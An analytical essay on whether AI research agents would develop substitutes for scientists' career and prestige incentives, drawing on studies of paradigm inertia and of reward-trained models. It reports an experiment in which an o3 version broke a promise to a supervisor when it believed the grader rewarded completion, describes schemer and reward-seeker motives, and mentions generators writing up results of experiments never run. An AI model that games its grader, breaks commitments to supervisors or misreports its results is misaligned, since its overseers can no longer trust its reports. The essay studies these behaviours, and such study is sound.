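# Whether AI researchers would acquire analogues of career and prestige incentives

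## How careers and reputations slow changes of mind among human scientists

An AI researcher is an AI system that carries out research, from the question to the written result, with little human direction. Such systems draw no salary, face no tenure committee and never retire, so they might give up a failing theory more easily than human scientists do. But they might also acquire substitutes for these incentives, because developers train them to raise scores, companies with products to sell run them, and some may come to keep a public record of past claims. An analogue of a career incentive is anything in an AI research process that, with the evidence held fixed, makes its questions or conclusions depend on protecting earlier work, standing or a score. To judge whether AI researchers would acquire such analogues, it helps to know what the human incentives are and how much of scientists' behaviour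 they explain.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the framework of theory, method and model results within which a scientific community works. A field shows paradigm inertia when it keeps a framework after the evidence favours leaving it. Some slowness is healthy, since most radical proposals are wrong and a field can gain from having a few stubborn members, so the term covers only delay beyond what is healthy. People usually agree only in hindsight on how much delay was healthy.

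The physicist Max Planck gave the best-known description of this pattern when he wrote that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up that already knows it. In another passage, which Diamond (1980) reprints in a note to *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, he remarked that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul". Planck's principle, as the idea came to be called, describes who changes their mind but doesn't explain why the others don't.

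### Where the inertia comes from

The reward for scientific work is largely recognition, which goes to whoever makes a discovery first. The sociologist Robert Merton built an account of scientists' behaviour on that rule in 1957. A biologist famous for discovering a mechanism would lose most of that recognition if the mechanism turned out not to exist. Switching to a rival theory would do little to replace it, because by the time the rival looked convincing, other people would have taken the early credit.

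A scientist's reputation can also depend on a claim they have defended in public. In *Quasi-Periodic Crystals*, his account of discovering crystals whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats, Dan Shechtman recalls the opposition of the chemist Linus Pauling, winner of two unshared Nobel prizes. Pauling published a rebuttal in *Nature* in October 1985, attributing the diffraction patterns to several ordinary crystals grown together, and went on attacking the idea in paper after paper. Each paper presumably made it more embarrassing for him to change his mind. An unknown scientist doesn't have this problem. *On the Process of Becoming a Great Scientist* gives the example of Einstein, who did his best work as a patent clerk, when he had no established career to lose by promoting radical ideas.

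Existing skills can also slow a change of mind. Until 2012 most leading work in machine learning used statistical methods valued for their mathematical elegance, and few people in the field took neural networks with many layers seriously. In December of that year a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate on a standard image-recognition test so sharply that the field began to reorganise around the technique, now called deep learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) reports that established researchers saw expertise that had taken a decade to build lose value within a few years, and that those who wanted to replace it first had to accept a drop in output. Being good at the old methods is therefore enough to make a researcher hesitate, even one who is neither vain nor attached to an old claim.

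The remaining cause is gatekeeping. Established figures review papers, edit journals and sit on grant panels, and they apply standards they learned under the old framework. Bao and colleagues conclude from earlier research that funding panels tend to mark down novel proposals, while journals and conferences can accept a new approach sooner. Gatekeeping can therefore hold back a scientist who is already convinced of a new approach, because someone who changes direction may find it easy to publish but hard to get funding.

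### When changing paradigm pays

A small illustrative model puts these pressures on one scale. Suppose a researcher has T working years left and produces a units of valued output a year under the old paradigm. Under the new one the yearly output would be b, but only after r years of retraining in which nothing comes out. Leaving also costs a lump of reputation, L, which the model counts in the same units. Changing paradigm pays when

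b(T − r) − L > aT

This inequality is the switching condition. Take a = 10, b = 14, r = 3 and L = 20, so that the new paradigm is 40 percent more productive. The left side is then 14T − 62 and the right side is 10T, and the two are equal at T = 15.5 years. A researcher with 30 years left gets 358 units by switching and 300 by staying, so they switch. A colleague with 12 years left gets 106 by switching and 120 by staying, so they stay. They may make these different choices even though they have read the same papers and agree about which theory is better.

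The general break-even, for b larger than a, is T = (br + L)/(b − a). It falls from 15.5 years to 10.5 if only the loss of reputation (L) is removed, and to 5 if only the retraining (r) is removed. If both are removed, everyone switches at once, however close to retirement. Gatekeeping affects b, because hostile reviewers lower what the new work earns. Lowering b from 14 to 12 raises the break-even from 15.5 years to 28, and most of a field does not switch.

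These numbers are invented, and the model omits both uncertainty about whether the new paradigm will succeed and the option of moving halfway, which many scientists take. It also treats b as known, when in practice scientists have to guess it. A scientist who thinks the new theory is false will expect little from working on it, and so will stay for reasons unrelated to r or L. To an outside observer, that scientist looks the same as one who privately accepts the theory but stays because switching would do too much damage to their career.

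### What happens when a star dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) is the most careful attempt to measure the influence of established scientists. It examines how publication in a subfield changed after the death of an eminent researcher, using 452 life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, a similarity algorithm from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, identified the articles closest to it in content. Each cluster of articles counted as a subfield. The study compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 matched subfields around comparable scientists who had not died, each of whom was assigned a hypothetical date of death.

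After the star's death, output by former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the controls, while output by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. After five years the increase had offset the decline. The growth was concentrated in highly cited work and reached nearly 40 percent for papers in the top 1 percent by citations. Most of the scientists behind the growth had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but cited newer literature and relied less on the star's work.

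Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had been blocking their rivals. Only three of the 452 sat on a grant panel of the US National Institutes of Health in the five years before death, and only three edited a journal. Work by outsiders grew more after a star's death when the star had been more eminent. It rose by about 13 percent in the subfields of stars with above-median citations, and by a statistically uncertain 4 percent in the rest. The most likely explanation is that outsiders avoid a field where they would have to challenge a leading figure. Subfields also grew less where the star's surviving collaborators held influential positions, which hints at gatekeeping, but these comparisons split the sample after the fact and can't establish cause.

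The study provides limited evidence about paradigm inertia. It concerns ordinary progress within a settled framework, and the newcomers' papers generally did not overturn what researchers in the subfield believed. It also measures who enters a field, so it provides no direct evidence about whether anyone changed their mind or refused to. The newcomers moved effort from other topics and did not raise their total output. The study does establish fairly convincingly that one person's standing can alter which questions other people work on, even if that person takes no action.

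### The price of moving

Outsiders who hesitate to enter a field may have sound reasons, because their work there is likely to have less impact. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill and colleagues measured how far scientists and inventors move from their own earlier work and how much impact the new work has. For papers, they compared the journals cited in a new article with those cited in its author's earlier articles. Across millions of papers and patents, impact fell steeply as the distance grew. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over five decades. It also appeared when outside shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic pushed people into new areas, which makes it harder to explain the penalty by saying that only scientists whose earlier research was failing had moved.

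In the switching condition, a large pivot usually brings b below a, at least for a while, and while b is below a, no number of remaining years makes the move worthwhile. The reason for the penalty is less clear than its size. Newcomers may do weaker work because they lack the skills, or reviewers and readers may undervalue good work from people they don't know. A reviewer for The Unjournal raised further possibilities in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. Timing could matter because work that crosses fields is often recognized late, and an early citation count would miss that recognition.

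Machine-learning researchers who stuck with their earlier work after deep learning took off tended to be cited less, which at first seems to contradict the idea that careers slow changes of mind. Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 scientists who had published at one of the two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers there until 2022. They scored each scientist's persistence from 0 to 100 by how similar in meaning the new papers were to the older ones. Before deep learning took off, persistence had no clear relation to citations. From 2013 on, a score ten points higher was associated with a citation rank about two percentiles lower.

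The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of moves. Hill and colleagues average over moves in all directions, mostly into areas where newcomers were not especially needed. In machine learning after 2012, the whole field and its main conferences were moving in the same direction. Even then, the same ten points of persistence went with roughly 0.3 more papers a year at these conferences. Researchers who wanted influence therefore had a reason to change, but those whose departments counted papers had a reason to carry on as before.

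Scientists who had been successful before the shift adapted more slowly, as did those in long-established teams, as one would expect if they had more to lose. The regressions compare each scientist across years, which removes fixed differences in talent. But scientists still choose whether to persist, and the models explain only about 3 percent of the variation in citation impact, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

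### Age and the acceptance of new theories

If career incentives were the main thing slowing the acceptance of new ideas, age should predict who resists them, because the switching condition becomes harder to meet as T shrinks. The classic test, by Hull, Tessner and Diamond, was published in *Science* in 1978. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, it followed the written opinions of 78 scientists on the evolution of species in the decade after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. Scientists who rejected evolution were on average about ten years older than those who accepted it, but age explained little of who ended up on which side. This is possible because two groups can differ in average age while most of their members are in the same age range, which makes age a poor guide to any one person's opinion.

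Diamond repeated the exercise with cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics in the study of history, and found that year of birth accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in acceptance. In geology, older scientists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones did. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, describe the evidence for Planck's principle as generally mixed, and suggest that older geologists could risk an unorthodox view because their jobs were secure.

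That suggestion affects how to read all of these results. Growing older shortens T, which favours staying. A secure post makes being wrong in public less damaging, which favours moving, but decades of fame raise L again. Because these effects oppose each other, age is a poor way to detect career incentives, and a weak correlation with it is compatible with strong incentives or with none.

The answer also depends on what counts as openness. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, an analysis of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946, found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on recent ideas. The teams most likely to do so paired a young first author with an experienced last author, who in biomedicine is normally the head of the laboratory. Trying out an idea in a paper is a smaller commitment than accepting a theory, and senior scientists often seem willing to support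 this when someone else does the retraining.

### Incentives or sincere belief

None of this evidence distinguishes scientists who are protecting their careers from those who honestly weigh the evidence differently, because fame and conviction grow together. Someone who has worked with a framework for thirty years has a stake in it, but also knows many things it explains that critics have never heard of. An outsider who avoids a star scientist's subfield may fear the star's displeasure or think the star is probably right.

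Scientists sometimes seem to resist a new idea mainly because of what they already believe, rather than to protect their careers or reputations. *A paradigm shift, or a paradigm adjustment?* (2021) examines a dispute over how *Phillyrea angustifolia*, a shrub of the olive family, reproduces. Accepting the new account meant giving up an established paradigm, and biologists resisted mainly on grounds of parsimony. They counted the loss of a theory that had served well against the new explanation, which is a defensible way to reason even when it delays the right answer.

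Hardened opinion alone can also produce Planck's pattern, in which a field changes its mind as its older members die, even if no scientist has a personal stake in the outcome. *Social Effects in Science* (2009) describes a simulation in which scientists form opinions from experiments and from one another. Older agents come to hold extreme views that new results barely change. Replacing them with newcomers of more moderate opinion helps a better theory spread, provided the experimenters trust their own results enough.

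An experiment that gave the same scientist the same evidence twice, once with a reputation at stake and once without, would settle whether reputation slows changes of mind. Nobody can run it on people, because they remember the first round and cannot put their careers aside for the second. Something close to it is possible with an AI system, because an experimenter can start the same model afresh as often as needed and change a single fact about its situation.

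### What an AI researcher is made of

The AI systems in question are built around large language models. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves in every task. They normally stay the same while the model is in use. Its context is the text available to it in the current task: instructions, documents, results, and its own earlier output. A model can therefore "change its mind" in two ways. New evidence in the context can alter its answer within minutes, but that change is lost when the context is gone. A lasting change requires further training, which produces new weights. Developers also replace whole models every few months, which is roughly like one generation of scientists replacing another.

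A model is first trained to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including the scientific literature, which reflects whatever attachments its authors had. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model makes many attempts at a task, and a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the training reward. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. This process can shape a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't want the reward or have any representation of it.

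An agent is a model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop. The model issues a command, such as a search or code to run, the result enters its context, and it decides on the next step. Nothing carries over from one project to the next unless the software saves notes to a file that a later run can read.

At the end of 2026, AI researchers of this kind search the literature, write and run experiments in code, analyse data, prove new theorems and draft papers, sometimes in teams of dozens or hundreds of agents. People still commonly choose the problem and take responsibility for the result. AI systems also propose hypotheses for human scientists to pursue. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that senior scientists in every field were less willing than junior ones to take up these hypotheses, and that the difference was largest in the social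 sciences. Its main conclusions held whether seniority was measured by citations, publications or years since entering research. The senior scientists' experience may have made them better at spotting weak ideas, or they may have had more invested in their own ideas.

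## What AI researchers lack, and what would count as a substitute

According to the argument that AI researchers would be free of career pressures, both deterrents in the switching condition, retraining (r) and lost reputation (L), are close to zero for them. A model can read a paper on a new method and apply it minutes later, so r is small. If an operator clears the model's context or starts a fresh copy, the model has no earlier claims to defend, so L is small too. An AI researcher would then switch as soon as the new paradigm's output, b, exceeded the old one's, a.

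Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that human institutions often rely on people keeping one identity. But operators can copy, replace or reconfigure AI agents, which weakens reputational incentives. Törnberg sees this mostly as a problem, because reputation also helps keep scientists reviewing one another's papers. Törnberg would instead hold the people and organisations that operate the agents accountable, as the experimental journal MoltJournal does.

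Weaker career and prestige incentives could still be useful. According to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), human scientists have strong reasons to choose incremental projects that keep their output steady, so few attempt risky problems that may take many years to settle. AI scientists might attempt them, though the paper calls this discussion speculative.

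Djajadikerta (2026), in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, compares Einstein with Henri Poincaré, a leading mathematician who reached much of the same mathematics but could not bring himself to give up the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light. A fresh copy of a model seems to be in Einstein's position, but Djajadikerta doubts that this is enough. An AI system that generates hypotheses also needs a way to judge them, and usually the only measure available is agreement with existing science, for instance through a simulated peer review. A radical reframing would do badly on that measure for the same reason it does badly with human reviewers. In the switching condition this lowers b, while the argument for freedom concerns only r and L.

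An AI agent can still have a nonzero r in the middle of a project. Suppose it has a fixed number of hours and would need three of them to rebuild its code around a better approach. If the yearly outputs from the earlier example become hourly ones (a = 10, b = 14) and no reputation is at stake, switching produces more only if more than 10.5 hours remain, so an agent with eight hours left gets more done by carrying on. That choice is sensible because it depends only on the hours ahead, not on work already done. It would be a problem if the agent also reported that the old approach was better.

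The need to allocate resources is another reason to doubt that AI research would do without incentives altogether. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says that hiring, promotion, grants and reputation in science depend on credit, and argues that if credit goes, something else has to replace it. A laboratory that runs a thousand agents must still decide which lines of work get more computing time and which model to use next year. Whatever measure it uses could serve some of the functions that reputation serves among people.

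### Why a substitute needs no ambition

Selection can make AI researchers behave as if they had career incentives, even if they don't care about their standing. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites Smaldino and McElreath's 2016 result that selecting scientists by their publications can spread weaker research practices even when nobody deliberately cheats. Laboratories whose habits yield many papers do well, and others adopt those habits.

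Reinforcement learning acts on a model in a similar way, and there is a long-running dispute about what it produces. It could produce an incentive that the model represents and pursues, in which case the model acts on an internal estimate of what its grader (the program or model that scores its attempts) will reward. Or it could produce a disposition, in which case training has made some kinds of behaviour more likely and the model doesn't refer to reward at all. For example, if the grader gives retractions low scores, a model trained on those scores might avoid retracting a claim because it expects a lower score, or it might simply have become a model that seldom retracts.

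*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the best-known argument for dispositions. In Turner's example, a person eats pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and learning strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward unless the person was already having them. Turner argues that, likewise, if someone presses a button to reward an AI system each time it puts trash in a can, training strengthens the routines that recognise trash and pick it up. The system may later work out what the button does, but its training has given it no reason to press it.

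Turner argues that training need not yield systems that want reward just because it selects for high reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. Selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the rewarded goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that head for red objects just as much as agents that want reward.

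Turner limits the argument to one family of learning algorithms and admits to not having analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. This gap matters for AI researchers because a language model has processed a lot of text about rewards, graders and benchmarks before reinforcement learning begins. Reasoning about the grader can therefore occur from the start, and reward can strengthen it by the mechanism Turner describes.

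Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, do not settle which motives training would produce. They rate a motive by its fitness, meaning how far the behaviour it produces causes training to keep it. In their basic model, three kinds of motive are equally fit. A reward-seeker wants the score itself. A schemer wants something else in the long run and earns high scores to stay in use. A kludge is a patchwork of narrower motives and habits that together happen to earn the highest score. All three behave alike in training, so a developer cannot tell from the scores which one has formed. Which one forms then depends partly on other influences, including what the model absorbed from human text and how simple each motive is to represent.

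Their general rule is that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". One of their examples resembles a concern for reputation. If a model tends to gain influence when developers say good things about it, training will tend to favour a model that seeks the developers' good opinion. Developers also test models before release and change the training when they dislike what they find, which adds a second round of selection. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), concedes that the account leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own motives.

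There is now direct evidence that training can produce models that act on what they believe the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of a version and trained each further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. For a version from late in the run, the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other copy.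 For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

Reinforcement learning had evidently made this model more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. The result doesn't quite refute Turner, who argued against expecting systems to value the reward signal for its own sake, because the method cannot distinguish such systems from ones that want a high score for some other purpose. The experiment also tested unfinished versions of the model, and the upward trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that a trained model will have only dispositions.

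A pursued incentive and a trained disposition can both act as analogues of a career incentive, but they call for different remedies and different tests. If a model adjusts its output to suit its grader, convincing it that nobody will score the result may be enough to change what it writes. A disposition would remain, and removing it takes further training. An experimenter who changes the stakes described in a prompt will detect a pursued incentive but can miss a disposition entirely. To find the disposition, the experimenter has to train two copies of the model on different rewards and compare their conclusions.

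### Four routes

A substitute for career and prestige incentives could come from four sources: selection by reward, imitation of human text, the situation an operator places the agent in, and its owner's choices.

Models could imitate the motives of human researchers because they learn from text by people who had careers. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that early training on human writing plausibly gives models human-like versions of concepts such as honesty, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. The same could hold for scientists' attachment to their own theories.

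But models do not seem to copy human bias automatically. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four experiments on political opinion with ten models, giving them no persona. In one of the original experiments, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. Across the four experiments, no model's answers correlated strongly with the human pattern. However, the comparison left out several models because they declined to answer so often, and the models may have had no party to be loyal to. The results are therefore little evidence of how a model would behave if it had a theory of its own to defend.

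The situation includes everything the operator puts in the agent's context, and a single paragraph there can change a conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running on the same model the same data and question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The agents differed only in a short statement of belief, for or against, which came with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the hundred to report. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects. The gap between their results was 72 percent of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey.

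The agents logged every step, so Miao and colleagues could also see how the gap arose. In the first round, the two groups' results were nearly identical. When the simplest analysis showed a negative effect, an anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent attributed a similar result to differences between countries and added controls. The gap widened with each round, and widened again when the agents chose what to report. Some gap remained even when the experimenters shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes. Yet 86 percent of the reports passed another AI system's review for major errors. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40 analyses, and 78 percent of these were accepted by most of their reviewers.

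*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found a weaker effect. Differing expectations changed its agents' results only modestly, while instructions to look for confirmation changed them much more. A stated belief's influence probably depends on how much an agent can search before it reports, which would be consistent with the other experiment, where no gap appeared in the first round. An agent's earlier output is also part of its situation. Its effect is tested separately in experiments on self-commitment, a model's tendency to keep an answer because the context presents it as the model's own.

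The owner decides which questions the agents pursue, which model does the work and which results are published. Even if every agent were impartial, the published record could still be biased, because the owner can run many analyses and release the convenient ones. An analysis in the experiment by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Törnberg wants people to set the goals of AI research but says institutions will need safeguards to keep its conclusions independent of the outcomes people want. Rules on AI authorship also matter, since they help settle whether the system or its owner gets credit.

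The table matches the pressures on human scientists with what might bring them back.

| Pressure on human scientists | Why an AI researcher lacks it by default | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, posts and credit for discoveries | It has no salary or promotion to win | Training rewards that depend on citations, ratings or acceptance |
| Reputation tied to a public claim (L) | A fresh copy has made no claims | A lasting name and record, or its own earlier claims in its context |
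| Years invested in old skills (r) | It can apply a new method after reading about it | Habits fixed in the weights |
| Few working years left (T) | It does not age | A budget or deadline that leaves too little time to start again |
| Dependence on gatekeepers (b) | It needs no grant or academic post | Reviewers whose scores steer its work, or an owner who picks which results to publish |

### Three tests

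Many things can make an AI researcher cling to a wrong answer, and most of them have nothing to do with incentives. Three questions help to separate the cases:

- **Stake:** with the evidence held fixed, does changing what the system stands to gain or lose change its conclusion?
- **Protection:** does the change protect earlier work, standing or a score?
- **Persistence:** does the effect last from one task to the next?

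An analogue of a career incentive has to pass both the stake test and the protection test. The longer it persists, the more damage it could do, since an effect that disappears when the context ends may spoil one paper but is unlikely to hold back a field.

The stake test requires an experiment because a transcript of one run isn't enough. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove a version of this for evidence. For any run an evaluator might observe, two agents could produce exactly that run but respond differently once someone changes the data. The same reasoning applies to stakes. An agent that defends a theory because the evidence supports it can write the same report as one that defends it to protect a score. Their behavior differs only when the score stops depending on the theory.

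The o3 experiment clearly passes the stake test, because the model's belief about the grader changed its behaviour in a way that served its score. The effect was in the weights and appeared across a range of coding tasks, so it has some persistence. But the model was choosing whether to keep a promise, and nobody has used this method to show that a model's scientific conclusions shift in the same way. The agents with assigned beliefs did reach different conclusions from the same evidence, but they had no earlier work or standing to protect, and the belief would vanish with the prompt. Their behaviour was therefore a bias without a career incentive behind it, although a real stake described in the prompt might have a similar effect.

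A plain reasoning error can look even more like stubbornness. In one run, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels), from the dataset and then asked an agent which gene identifies those cells. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and gave it as the answer anyway. In other runs, they altered the data to support a different answer from the usual one. Agents running on Claude models followed the altered data in 61 percent of these runs and kept the usual answer in 30 percent.

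The agents fail the protection test because every run began afresh and they had no previous answer to protect, though a historian who saw a human scientist behave this way might suspect a reputation was at stake. Zhang and Li also repeated ten of the tasks with meaningless labels in place of the gene names. The share of runs that followed the altered evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent, although the benchmark still gave credit only for the original answer. The new labels removed most of what the agents could recall about the genes without changing what earned credit, so prior knowledge is the most likely cause of the error. This error would pass the persistence test, since knowledge stored in the weights is available in every new task, so persistence counts for little by itself.

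Errors of this sort seem to be common. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined more than 25,000 agent runs and found that agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the traces and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 percent. The study did not compare runs with different stakes, so these figures measure poor reasoning from any cause. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even in pilot runs, which led the experimenters to require a minimum period of exploration. To show that something like a career incentive was at work, an experiment would have to find that agents stay with an approach longer when they would lose a score or a record by abandoning it than when they would lose nothing.

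## Training rewards based on citations and human ratings

A developer who wants an AI researcher to choose good questions has to reward good choices in training, but nobody can measure how good a question is when someone first asks it. Scientists' reactions are a substitute that is easy to collect, because anyone can count citations and scientists can rate ideas directly. A developer can use this data to train a reward model that predicts human or community judgements, then use its predictions as the training reward for a second model that proposes research. The second model is rewarded for ideas that scientists would probably cite or praise, so it could come to favour prestigious topics even though it has no career.

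### An idea generator trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built such a system in three stages and called the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. They began with 2.1 million preprints posted through 2024 and paired papers from the same narrow subject category with similar publication dates. They labelled the more cited paper in each pair as the better one, and kept only pairs where the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30 percent of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, about 83 percent of them in physics.

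The second stage was a judge, a language model that read both papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, wrote out some reasoning, and picked the paper it predicted would have more citations. Reinforcement learning gave it a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one. In tests the judge saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Training raised accuracy on 1,000 new pairs from 69.7 to 82.7 percent for the larger of the two main versions and from 58.1 to 77.3 percent for the smaller. On papers from 2025, all later than the papers in the training pairs, accuracy rose from 71.7 to 83.1 percent for the larger version and from 64.7 to 80.9 percent for the smaller.

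GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 81.6 percent on the first test without this training. Evidently, large models can already predict fairly well what scientists cite, presumably because they were trained on so much of scientists' writing.

In the third stage, Tong and colleagues used the smaller judge to train an idea generator. The generator received the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and wrote a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It did this several times for each paper, the judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won:

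r_i = (1/(G − 1)) Σ s(o_i, o_j), summed over all j other than i

Here G is the number of ideas, o_i is the idea being scored, and s(o_i, o_j) is 1 if the judge predicts more citations for o_i than for o_j and 0 otherwise. With five ideas there are ten comparisons, and each idea takes part in four. An idea that wins three of its four gets a reward of 0.75. The five rewards always average 0.5, because there are ten wins in total and each is worth 0.25. The training algorithm compares each reward with that average, so it makes the model more likely to produce ideas like one that scored 0.75 and less likely to produce ideas like one that scored 0.25.

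The reward is therefore relative. Training reinforces the idea that looks most citable even if all five are poor, and discourages the one that looks least citable even if all five are excellent. The reward does not depend on whether an idea would work, since nobody carries it out.

To evaluate the generator, Tong and colleagues asked three other language models to vote on which of two ideas would collect more citations. The larger generator beat its untrained version for 81.5 percent of test papers, and for 83 percent of papers from later in 2025. They also trained another copy of it using an untrained judge, and this copy won 73 and 70.5 percent of the time on the same two sets. This comes close to the two-copy experiment that can reveal a trained disposition, because the starting model and the source papers were the same and only the reward differed. It is fairly good evidence that a reward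 can change which questions an AI researcher proposes, and the change would persist because it is in the weights.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that the ideas got better. The evaluators answered the same question about citations that the judge had answered in training, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test any of the ideas experimentally.

*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) describes a similar system for computer science. Its reward model takes a research goal and an idea for reaching it, and predicts how heavily other papers will cite the idea. Training on that reward raised the share of ideas that evaluators considered high-impact from 30.66 to 51.66 percent. Its designers included the goal because a reward based on abstracts alone may reflect how a paper phrases its results or how popular its topic is.

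### What matching removes and what it leaves

Matching papers by category and date removes two obvious distortions. Papers in large fields collect more citations, and older papers have had longer to collect them. The judge also never sees who wrote a paper, so it can't simply favour famous names.

But hiding the names doesn't remove their effect on the labels. If well-known laboratories attract more citations and also prefer certain topics, a judge can learn to favour those topics even when it can't see the names. Tong and colleagues checked for this with two sets of paired papers. In the first set, of 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same category and the same quarter of the year. The second set had 245 pairs with similar text. Training improved both versions of the judge on both sets, by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so the judge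 had learned something beyond a paper's authorship and broad subject.

Some of what the judge learned could still be fashion. A category such as machine learning contains hundreds of topics, and a few of them are popular in any given year. Framing matters too, since the judge reads only a title, an abstract and a date, and some authors are better than others at making a result sound important. A paper that attracts attention in its first months also tends to attract more later, because researchers often find papers through other papers' reference lists. For the 2025 papers, Tong and colleagues used citation counts from 22 July 2026, when none was more than nineteen months old. An idea that takes ten years to catch on would do badly in such a count, and they list delayed impact as a limitation.

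One of their examples shows how this might affect the choice of questions. The source paper had found that a common way of training language models to reason mostly strengthens what the model can already do. The untrained generator proposed changing the model before that training so that it would produce a wider range of answers. The trained generator proposed a smaller change, a bonus during training for answers the model would normally be unlikely to give. All three evaluators preferred the smaller change. One called it "better-branded", and another argued that researchers adopt and cite adjustments to a reward faster than methods that require retraining the underlying model.

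Neither evaluator's reason has much to do with whether the trained generator's idea would work, although that idea may well have been the better one, and ease of adoption is a real virtue in a method. The more ambitious proposal lost partly because other people would have found it inconvenient, which is also a common reason human scientists avoid ambitious proposals. Both abstracts also described successful experiments that nobody had run, because the generator's instructions were to write as if for a typical academic paper. A judge that has learned that papers with strong results get cited may therefore reward a generator for claiming strong results. This is only one example, which Tong and colleagues chose for illustration.

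A reward based on citations wouldn't always slow a change of paradigm. Bao and colleagues found that machine-learning researchers who persisted with their earlier work after 2012 tended to be cited less, so an AI researcher trained on citations from that period would have had a reason to switch. Before 2012, the same kind of reward would have steered it away from neural networks. In the switching condition, a citation reward sets b, the value of output under the new paradigm, according to how much the community currently cites such work. An AI researcher trained this way would tend to leave an old framework when everyone else did, more like a junior scientist who needs to publish than an eminent one defending a legacy.

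### Does the judgement generalise?

Tong and colleagues conclude that their judge has learned general patterns of scientific value, not merely what is popular. They base this on its improved accuracy on later papers and on measures and fields it had not trained on. For 611 pairs of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, the larger judge picked the one with the better review scores 88.5 percent of the time, up from 76.8 percent before training. For 599 pairs that differed in online attention, its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 86.3 percent. A version trained only on computer science papers also got better at predicting citations in physics and mathematics.

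These tests rule out that the judge memorised quirks of one dataset. They are weaker evidence of scientific value, because the same community produces all the measures. Most people who review for a machine-learning conference also write and cite machine-learning papers, and many of them discuss those papers online. Any blind spot they share will show up in the reviews, the citations and the online attention. Success on papers from 2025 shows that tastes didn't change much in a year. A harder test would be to train a judge only on papers from before 2012 and see how it rates the neural-network papers that most of the field was then ignoring.

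The judge by Tong and colleagues also did much worse when another group tested it. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,056 comparisons of research ideas. It reduced each paper to a summary of its question, motivation, methods and planned experiments, so that an evaluator had to judge the idea without the results. On pairs of closely similar papers with different citation rates, the judge was right 60.6 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50 percent. This was still the best result among the 23 existing evaluators tested. On pairs that differed in peer review, it was right 51.6 percent of the time.

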